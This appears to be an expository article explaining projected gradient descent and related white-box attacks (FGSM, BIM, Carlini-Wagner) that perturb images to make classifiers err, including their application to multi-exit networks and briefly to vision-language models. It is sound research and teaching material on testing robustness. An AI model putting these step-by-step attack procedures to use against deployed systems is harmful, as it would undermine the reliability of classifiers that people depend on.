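# Projected gradient descent as a white-box adversarial attack, and its variants for networks with multiple exits

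## Adversarial examples, white-box attackers and networks with several exits

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm for finding a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier give a wrong answer. At each step, it calculates how the classifier's error changes with each part of the input, then moves the input slightly in the direction that raises the error, keeping the total change within a fixed bound. Researchers use it as the standard test of whether an image classifier withstands an attacker who knows the classifier completely. Most of that research concerns networks with a single output. Some networks can stop computing and output a prediction at any of several depths, so an attacker must choose which of their outputs to target.

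### Losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$, for instance an image written as a list of pixel values, and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts cat. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class $y$, or $L = -\log p_y$. The loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a horse.

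The loss depends on the network's weights $\theta$ and the input image $x$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, using the gradient with respect to $\theta$. An attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, using the gradient with respect to $x$. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes both gradients.

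### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value in the valid range. Their search was only approximate, but it found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network. Random noise was far less harmful. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 on the same scale reduced accuracy to zero.

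The altered images also fooled networks they weren't made for. Across six MNIST models, one model's adversarial examples caused error rates of 2% to 87.1% in the others.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to many inputs to add up to a large change in the output, and that the complexity of deep networks has little to do with it. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with weights of average size 0.1, shifting each value by only 0.03 raises the score by about 9. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the input gradient,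 and a maxout network then misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. Work on adversarial examples continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### What the attacker knows and may change

A claim that a network resists attack means little until someone specifies the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In this literature, the attacker usually tries to make the network output any wrong label, though a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Papers differ on whether an altered image counts as an adversarial example if the network had already misclassified the original.

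The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret. They add that resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to a less informed one, but not the reverse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes the setting's popularity to the fact that it permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), the attacker also knows about any procedure that the defender runs at prediction time, and lacks only the state of the random number generator. By that standard, an attacker on a network with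 several exits knows where the exits are and which rule chooses among them.

The attacker's capability is a limit on the change. The most common limit is the l-infinity ball around the original image, meaning all images $x'$ in which no value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. The altered image must also be a valid image. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the two conditions are

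$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

where $d$ is the number of values.

The usual bound for small colour images is 8/255. An ordinary digital image stores red, green and blue at each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this bound lets each number change by up to 8. A red value of 100 can become any value from 92 to 108. A red value of 250 can fall to 242 but rise only to 255, and attack code enforces this limit by clipping, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Some papers write the same bound as $\epsilon = 8$, and others as 0.031. The usual bound for MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, is 0.3.

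The bound is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that the change not alter what the picture shows. With $\epsilon$ above 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could label them all correctly. Real attackers also need not stay within such a bound. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited" but think it useful because a network that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

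### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Papers on networks with several exits often call it adversarial test accuracy. The attack must be named because nobody can check every image in the ball. If an image has 3,072 values and each can be any of 17 whole numbers, the ball holds about $10^{3780}$ images. An attack tries only a few well-chosen ones. If it fails, a better attack may still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy against the worst allowed change.

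In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. One of these networks classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. When the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% after the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

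Mądry and colleagues had built that network by adversarial training, which they wrote as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding, with the weights fixed, the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep even that highest loss low. For each batch of images, the trainer runs an attack such as PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. PGD only approximates the maximum, and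 45.8% is far from that ideal. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The same architecture reached 95.2% on them when Mądry and colleagues trained it in the normal way.

### Networks with several exits

A conventional network spends the same computation on every image. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, argue against this using two photographs of horses, one in a standard pose that a small network could recognise and one from an unusual angle that needs a large network. A multi-exit network handles both because it has classifiers at intermediate depths, where easy images can exit early. Designers have since extended the idea from image classifiers to transformers and large language models (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Weaponizing the Exit*).

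In *BranchyNet*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) added a side branch after each of the first two layers of AlexNet, an eight-layer image network. Each branch has one or two layers of its own and ends in a softmax, so the network has three exits, counting the original output. They trained the network to minimise a weighted sum of the three exits' cross-entropy losses.

Attacks on a network with several exits depend on how the exits share layers. If the blocks of layers are numbered from the input upwards, exit 1 uses block 1 and its own small classifier, exit 2 uses blocks 1 and 2 and its own classifier, and so on. Each exit together with the layers below it is a complete network. These networks share blocks but not classifiers, and the shared parts are nested, so exit 3, like exit 1, depends on the output of block 1.

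Training several exits on shared layers can reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that adding one classifier to a standard network could reduce the accuracy of its final output by up to 7%, and that the drop was larger the earlier they placed the classifier. They suspected that the early classifier made the shared layers learn features useful to it and discard information that later layers needed. Early layers also tend to capture fine detail, while classification needs coarse features of the whole image. Their architecture, MSDNet, keeps coarse and fine features at every depth and connects each layer directly to all later ones, so later layers can bypass features that an early exit has distorted.

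Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, started from ready-made networks instead. They attached six internal classifiers at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation, and either froze the original weights and trained only the classifiers or trained everything together. In a frozen 16-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the final output was right on 59% of test images, but at least one of the seven outputs was right on 75%. The exits therefore disagree fairly often even without an attacker, although they share most of their layers.

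### An easy image and a hard one

The exit rule determines which exit gives the prediction. Under a common rule, the network stops at the first exit where its confidence, measured by the highest softmax probability, passes a threshold. Suppose a three-exit network with a threshold of 0.9 at each exit classifies Huang and colleagues' two horse images, with probabilities invented for this example.

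The image of the horse in the standard pose goes through block 1, and exit 1 gives "horse" a probability of 0.97. That passes the threshold, so the network returns "horse" and never runs blocks 2 and 3.

The horse at the odd angle also goes through block 1, but exit 1 gives "dog" 0.45 and "horse" 0.35. The network discards this wrong guess because 0.45 is too low, and passes the features from block 1 to block 2. Exit 2 gives "horse" 0.70 and exit 3 gives "horse" 0.88. Both are still too low, but no layers remain after exit 3. BranchyNet returns the last exit's answer for any input that gets that far. Kaya and colleagues return the most confident answer from any exit, which here is also the "horse" from exit 3.

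BranchyNet measures confidence by entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. An image exits when its entropy is below the threshold. (*BranchyNet* mistakenly omits the minus sign from the formula; *DistrEE* (2025) includes it.) Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, compared with 0.83 for the cat, dog and horse probabilities above. In the three-exit AlexNet on CIFAR-10, 65.6% of test images left at the first exit, 25.2% at the second and 9.2% at the last. Average time per image on a GPU fell from 3.15 to 1.30 milliseconds, and accuracy rose from 78.38% to 79.19%.

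### Anytime and budgeted prediction

In the example of the two horses, the image determines the exit. In anytime prediction, an outside limit determines it, regardless of the image. For example, when a phone app needs an answer immediately, the network returns the output of the last exit it has reached. Researchers therefore report accuracy in this setting separately for each exit, over all test images.

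In budgeted prediction, the operator has a fixed amount of computation for a whole batch of images and can divide it unevenly among them. The network's confidence on each image determines where that image exits. To set the confidence thresholds, Huang and colleagues assume that an image reaching any exit has the same chance $q$ of leaving there. With $q$ at one half and three exits, the shares leaving are 57%, 29% and 14%. They choose $q$ to fit the budget, then adjust the thresholds on held-out images until about the right share leaves at each exit. Accuracy is a single figure for the batch, based on the prediction the network returns for each image. *NEO-KD* (2023), a paper on defending such networks, averages the chosen exit's prediction with those of the earlier exits.

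Under anytime prediction, even an attacker who knows every weight may not know which exit will produce the prediction. Under budgeted prediction, the attacker can compute which exit any image will use, but changing the image can change the exit. Suppose an attacker alters the easy horse image until exit 1 gives "dog" 0.50 and "horse" 0.45. Exit 1 is now wrong, but its confidence is now too low for the network to stop there, so the image moves on to exit 2. The attacker did not target exit 2, which may well classify the image correctly as a horse.

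Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Triple Wins* that they knew of no earlier study of attacks and defences for networks that choose among several outputs. They pointed out that having several losses gives an attacker more ways to build an attack. PGD increases a single number, but a three-exit network has three losses, each with its own gradient, and the attacker has only one image to change. The attacker must therefore choose which loss, or which combination of losses, to increase.

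## How projected gradient descent finds an adversarial example

Once the attacker has chosen a single loss to increase, the search for an adversarial example becomes a constrained maximisation. The network's weights $\theta$, the image $x$ and its true label $y$ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; x' \in [0,1]^d$$

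The loss can have many separate peaks inside the ball, and the ball contains too many images to check one by one, so PGD searches for an approximate maximum. It treats the loss as linear near the current image, takes the small step that increases this linear loss most, and repeats from the new image.

### The best step for a linear loss

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $x$, with one entry $g_i$ for each pixel value. For a small change $\delta$,

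$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The l-infinity bound limits each $\delta_i$ to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, whatever the other entries are, so the attacker can maximise each term $g_i \delta_i$ of the sum separately. The best choice is $\delta_i = \epsilon$ if $g_i$ is positive and $\delta_i = -\epsilon$ if it is negative. This gives $\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which raises the linear loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

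The step depends only on the sign of each $g_i$. Suppose the gradient is $(3, -0.5, 0.01)$. The sign step $(\epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon)$ raises the linear loss by $3.51\epsilon$. A step along the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry reaches the bound, is about $(\epsilon, -0.17\epsilon, 0.003\epsilon)$. It raises the loss by only $3.08\epsilon$ because it changes the second and third values by much less than the bound allows.

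Taking the sign step once, from the original image and with the whole bound, gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

For logistic regression with two classes, this attack is exact, because the loss depends on the image only through one weighted sum and always rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

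In a deep network, the linear approximation can fail well before the edge of the ball. Suppose moving one coordinate by $\delta$ changes the loss by $\delta(0.02 - \delta)$. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is positive, so FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.03$ moves to $\delta = 0.03$, where the loss is lower than at the start. Two steps of 0.005 would have reached the peak at $\delta = 0.01$.

Training can also cause this kind of failure. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a network trained on single-step attacks may learn to weaken those attacks while stronger adversarial examples remain in the ball.

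### The update and the algorithm

PGD takes several sign steps of a size $\alpha$ that is usually smaller than $\epsilon$, and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_B\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $B$ is the set of allowed images. The projection $\Pi_B$ replaces a point outside $B$ with the nearest point in $B$ and leaves points in $B$ unchanged. Mądry and colleagues print the formula with the gradient at $x$ instead of $x^t$, presumably by mistake. The gradient's signs would then never change, and repeated steps would only lead to the same corner of the ball that FGSM reaches in one step.

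The full attack takes an image $x$ with label $y$, a bound $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $T$:

1. Draw a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ for each pixel value, add these numbers to $x$, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Call the result $x^0$ and set $t = 0$.
2. Run the network forward on $x^t$ and compute the loss.
3. Run backpropagation to obtain the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $x^t$.
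4. Compute $z = x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.
5. Clip each $z_i$ to the range from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$.
6. Clip each $z_i$ to the range from 0 to 1, and call the result $x^{t+1}$.
7. Increase $t$ by 1. If $t < T$, return to line 2.
8. Return $x^T$.

PGD-20 is this procedure with $T = 20$. Researchers still use it on much newer models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) applies it to the image inputs of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, which answer questions about pictures.

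*Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) describes an attack library that accepts only models that return a single vector of class scores, so it can't attack a multi-exit network without adaptation.

Kim also tells users to scale images to the range from 0 to 1 and to put any further normalisation inside the model. Otherwise $\epsilon$ is in the wrong units. Many image networks subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, often around 0.25. An attacker who applied a bound of 8/255 after that division would allow changes of only about 2/255 in the image itself, and the network would look more robust than it is.

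A targeted attack lowers the loss on the wrong label that the attacker wants, $y_{\text{target}}$, so the sign of the step reverses:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_B\big(x^t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y_{\text{target}}))\big)$$

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used a targeted attack of this kind on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their target was the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for the original image. An untargeted attack may only make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another, while this target produces more interesting mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

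### Why an attack that climbs the loss has "descent" in its name

Optimisation theory usually states problems as minimisations, and gradient descent minimises a function by subtracting its gradient. Maximising $L$ is the same as minimising $-L$, whose gradient is $-\nabla L$. Subtracting $-\nabla L$ adds $\nabla L$, so descent on $-L$ is ascent on $L$. This is why Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function".

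The word "gradient" is also slightly loose, since the attack keeps only the signs of the gradient's components. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, show how the attack fits the classical projected gradient method. The sign of a non-zero number is the number divided by its absolute value, so PGD is the classical method with a separate step size for each coordinate, set only by the current gradient. They warn that such step sizes can prevent convergence even on convex problems, which are comparatively easy to optimise.

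Mądry and colleagues say they use signs because this makes the step size simpler to choose. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9999, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to any logit is at most 0.0001 in absolute value. A step proportional to the gradient might then hardly move the image, but the same multiplier could produce a far larger step once the network becomes less certain. A sign step moves every value with a non-zero gradient by exactly $\alpha$ in both cases.

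### Projection as clipping

The squared distance between a point $z$ and a candidate point $v$ is $\sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2$. In the l-infinity ball, each $v_i$ can take any value from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$, regardless of the others. The nearest point therefore comes from minimising each term separately. If $z_i$ is within its range, it stays where it is. If not, it moves to the nearer end:

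$$\Pi(z)_i = \min(\max(z_i,\; x_i - \epsilon),\; x_i + \epsilon)$$

Clipping each coordinate separately gives the exact projection onto the l-infinity ball, because the ball is a box, a set that limits each coordinate to its own interval.

The valid pixel range is also a box, and the intersection of two boxes is a box. The allowed interval for coordinate $i$ runs from the larger of $x_i - \epsilon$ and 0 to the smaller of $x_i + \epsilon$ and 1. If $z_i$ is above this interval, clipping it to the ball and then to the pixel range moves it to the smaller of the two upper limits, which is the nearest allowed value. The same holds at the lower end, so the two clips give the exact projection onto the set of allowed images. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) writes PGD this way, with the clip to the ball inside the clip to the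 pixel range.

An image with two pixel values illustrates both clips. Let $x = (0.50, 0.98)$, $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.02$. The ball spans 0.47 to 0.53 for the first value and 0.95 to 1.01 for the second. Suppose the random start is $(0.48, 0.99)$ and both entries of the gradient are positive at every step.

| Step | After adding 0.02 | After the clip to the ball | After the clip to the pixel range |
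|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 1.01) | (0.50, 1.01) | (0.50, 1.00) |
| 2 | (0.52, 1.02) | (0.52, 1.01) | (0.52, 1.00) |
| 3 | (0.54, 1.02) | (0.53, 1.01) | (0.53, 1.00) |

At step 1, 1.01 is exactly on the ball's edge, so the clip to the ball leaves it unchanged, but it is reduced to 1 because a pixel value can't exceed 1. At step 3, the first value also overshoots, and the clip to the ball brings it back from 0.54 to 0.53. The image is now at a corner of the allowed set and will stay there unless a gradient entry changes sign, in which case the corresponding pixel value moves back by 0.02.

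Some researchers use an l2 ball instead, which limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the change to a radius $r$. Projection then shrinks the whole change by one factor:

$$\Pi(x + \delta) = x + \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{r}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

With $r = 0.05$, projection onto the l2 ball scales a change of $(0.06, 0.08)$, which has length 0.10, down to $(0.03, 0.04)$. Clipping each entry to 0.05 would instead give $(0.05, 0.05)$, whose length of 0.07 puts it outside the ball. The l2 bound also changes the best step for a linear loss to $\alpha g / \|g\|_2$, which points along the gradient, so values with large gradient entries change most. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the single-step version as the Fast Gradient L2 method.

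Projecting onto an l2 ball and then clipping to the pixel range also does not always find the nearest allowed image. Suppose the original image in this example is $(0.50, 1.00)$, so the step leads to $(0.56, 1.08)$. Shrinking the change gives $(0.53, 1.04)$, and clipping gives $(0.53, 1.00)$. This image is allowed, but $(0.55, 1.00)$ is also allowed and is closer to the point where the step ended. The order of the two operations matters here, although it does not when both constraints are boxes.

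*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that the l-infinity ball permits a wider range of changes than the l2 ball for the same numerical bound. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the total change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than 55 times the bound on each value. Using the same $\epsilon$ therefore does not make results under the two kinds of ball comparable.

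### Random starts and restarts

The simplest form of PGD starts at the original image, which can fail because the slope there may lead away from the highest loss. For example, suppose that $\epsilon = 0.03$ and that the loss along one coordinate has a low peak at $-0.01$, where the network still classifies the image correctly, and a valley at $0.01$, beyond which the loss rises steeply to the edge of the ball. At the original image, the loss increases towards the low peak, so small steps will always end near that peak. A start anywhere between $0.01$ and $0.03$ leads to the much higher loss at the edge. This range is a third of the interval, so a uniformly random start has a one in three chance of landing in it.

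Some attacks don't work if they start at $x$. The attack in TRADES, an adversarial training method, maximizes a loss that measures how much the network's probabilities on the altered image differ from those on the original. At the original image this difference is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient and its sign are also zero. The attack therefore begins by adding a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, as Kim describes.

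A random start also lets the attack reach points anywhere inside the ball, whereas FGSM from the original image can reach only the corners, as *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) observes. Single-step attacks can start randomly too. The one in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* uses part of the bound for a step with random signs and the rest for a step along the sign of the gradient, so the total change can't exceed $\epsilon$.

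PGD may still fail from one random start, so an attacker can run it again from other starts and keep, for each image, the result that is worst for the network. In the one-coordinate example, the probability that every run fails is $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, for three runs and about 0.03% for twenty. Restarts do not help if every run begins at $x$, because the same start and network produce the same sequence of images.

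Keeping the worst result for each image makes a much stronger attack than keeping the worst run for the whole test set. Suppose a network classifies 100 unaltered images correctly. One run of PGD fools it on images 1 to 40, and another on images 31 to 70. Each run alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they fool the network on 70 images, so the correct figure is 30%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses this rule with three restarts of PGD-20. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, using twenty restarts instead of one lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 93.2% to 90.4%.

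A correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. With ten classes, one run of the attack might end with a probability of 0.30 for the true class and less for every other class, which is a correct classification with a loss of 1.20. Another run might end with 0.40 for the true class and 0.60 for a wrong class, which is a misclassification with a loss of only 0.92. An evaluation of robust accuracy should therefore keep any misclassified image it finds and use the loss only to choose among images that are all misclassified or all correctly classified.

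The last image in a run need not be the most harmful one. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the standard implementations in three widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, run every step without checking whether an earlier step fooled the network.

### Step size and number of steps

A ball of radius $\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ wide, so a value that starts at one edge needs $2\epsilon/\alpha$ steps to reach the other. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, that is eight steps. A value that starts at the centre needs four. Published settings differ considerably in how far they let a value travel:

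| Attack | $\epsilon$ | $\alpha$ | Steps | Steps needed to cross the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 16 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 8 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 8 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 60 |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.025 | 20 | 8 |

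An attack doesn't always need enough steps to cross the whole ball. Kurakin and colleagues start at the original image, so eight steps of 1/255 reach the edge, with two left over. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a black pixel can only take values from 0 to 0.3. That range is 30 steps wide, so 40 steps are enough to cross it. The shortfall does slightly limit the seven-step attack on CIFAR-10, which can move a value by at most 14/255. A value that starts within 2/255 of one edge can't reach the opposite edge. With a uniform random start, this affects one in four values on average, ignoring the limits of the pixel range.

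An attack needs at least enough steps for a pixel value to cross the ball once. Gradient entries change sign as the image changes, so values need extra steps to turn back. The twenty-step attacks in the table let a value travel two and a half times the width of the ball.

Larger steps cross the ball faster but search it more coarsely. If $\alpha$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, every step sends each value with a non-zero gradient to an edge, so the attack only jumps between corners. Even a moderate fixed step can keep missing a peak. If the loss is highest at 0.51 along some coordinate and the current value is 0.50, a step of 0.02 moves the value to 0.52, then back to 0.50, and so on indefinitely. A smaller step would get closer to the peak, but the attack would need more steps to reach the area. Some later attacks, such as Auto-PGD, adjust the step size as they run.

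After the start, PGD involves no randomness unless the network itself does, so an attack that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same steps forever. Doldo and colleagues found that these cycles are common when PGD fails to fool a network. They occur on the boundary of the ball, where the gradient points towards a higher loss outside and the projection keeps moving the image back. Often the attack alternates between just two images. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as it returns to an earlier image. Their version fools the network on exactly the same images as the full run and uses up to 96% less computation, depending on the network.

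### The cost of an attack

Each step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. An attack with $T$ steps and $R$ starts needs $TR$ passes of each kind per image, plus forward passes to check the final predictions. FGSM needs one of each. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, PGD-20 with three starts takes 600,000 passes of each kind, not counting the final checks.

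Doldo and colleagues found that PGD usually succeeded within a few steps on an undefended ImageNet network, with a median of three at $\epsilon = 4/255$ and a step size of $\epsilon/4$. Against networks with defences, most successful attacks were also short, but some took thousands of steps, and nobody can tell in advance which images will need that many. They cite a long-standing recommendation to use at least 1,000 steps, and estimate that testing one network on ImageNet this way takes as many passes through the network as training it for 100 epochs.

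Adversarial training repeats the attack for every batch. With a seven-step attack, each weight update needs seven forward and backward passes for the attack and one more for the update, about eight times the computation of normal training. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in adding restarts during training, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

### FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method and PGD

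FGSM is PGD with one step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image. Between the two comes the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as FGSM "multiple times with small step size". It starts at the original image and clips after each step. On a 0-to-255 scale, the clip is

$$\min\{255,\; x_i + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \epsilon,\; z_i\}\}$$

They chose the number of steps as the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, enough to reach the edge of the ball with a moderate amount of computation. On all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, BIM fooled an Inception v3 network more often than FGSM did for bounds below 48. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest bound they tried, but raising the bound to 32 barely lowered it further. The purpose of their paper was to test attacks outside the computer, so they printed adversarial images, photographed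 them with a phone and found that the network still misclassified many of them.

BIM and PGD keep the image within an l-infinity ball in the same way, because projecting onto that ball is a clip. Tao and colleagues state that BIM's clip equals the projection onto the part of the ball within the pixel range. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described projected gradient descent as a gradient step followed by clipping all coordinates to a box, a year before Mądry and colleagues published their attack. A common claim is that the two methods differ, and Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, for instance, write that PGD projects the image back onto the ball "instead of clipping". This would be true of PGD with an l2 ball, where projection rescales the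 whole change to the image.

Misprinted formulas may have contributed to the confusion. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) and Carlini and Wagner both print BIM with the clip applied only to the step, which is then added to the current image. With that formula, ten steps of 1 can add up to a change of 10 even when $\epsilon$ is 8. Tuna and colleagues' formula adds each clipped step to the original image instead, so the total change could never exceed one step. The original definition by Kurakin and colleagues clips the whole image after every step, as PGD does.

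The usual form of PGD starts at a random point and allows restarts, whereas BIM always starts at $x$. Some papers also fix BIM's step size at $\epsilon/T$, so the image can't leave the ball and a value reaches the edge only if its gradient never changes sign. The name alone is not enough to identify which attack a paper used. One example in Kim calls the library's PGD function with the random start switched off, which makes it BIM.

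### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner fixed the outcome and looked for the smallest change that produces it. For a target class $t$, their l2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The function $f$ is the margin by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's. If the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is horse, $f$ is 2. It falls to zero when horse draws level with the highest of the others. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far beyond that point the attack should continue, and Carlini and Wagner normally set it to 0.

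The constant $c$ balances the size of the change against success. The attack barely changes the image and fails if $c$ is too small, but changes the image more than necessary if $c$ is too large. Carlini and Wagner searched for a good value in 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a common training optimiser, for a total of 200,000 steps per image and target. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, they wrote the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised $w$. They also used several random starting points, for the same reason as in PGD.

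They chose the logit margin after comparing seven objectives. The best objectives produced changes about a third as large as those from cross-entropy, which performed worst. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny near the original image and grows rapidly further away, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search. Using logits also helped against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant and then removes the division. The logits become so large that the cross-entropy gradient often rounds to zero, and a sign step then leaves the image unchanged. The margin between logits still has a usable gradient, and the new attacks succeeded on every image.

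Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack needed a different penalty because the l-infinity size of a change depends only on its largest entry. Penalising that size directly made the search oscillate between two entries, with each becoming the largest in turn. They instead penalised every entry above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all entries fell below it.

The extra effort of the Carlini-Wagner attack gained little over BIM under this bound. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, both attacks always succeeded, with an average bound of 0.013 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.014 for BIM. FGSM succeeded on only 51% of the images, with an average bound of 0.029.

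Later papers often use only the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack. In the results of Mądry and colleagues, for example, "CW" means PGD applied to that loss, with a fixed $\epsilon$ and no search for the smallest change to the input.

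## What a PGD result shows about robustness

A successful PGD attack proves that the network is not robust at the original image, because the altered image lies inside the allowed perturbation ball and the network misclassifies it. Anyone can confirm both facts by comparing the two images and running the network once. When PGD fails, the ball may still contain an image that the network misclassifies, so robust accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

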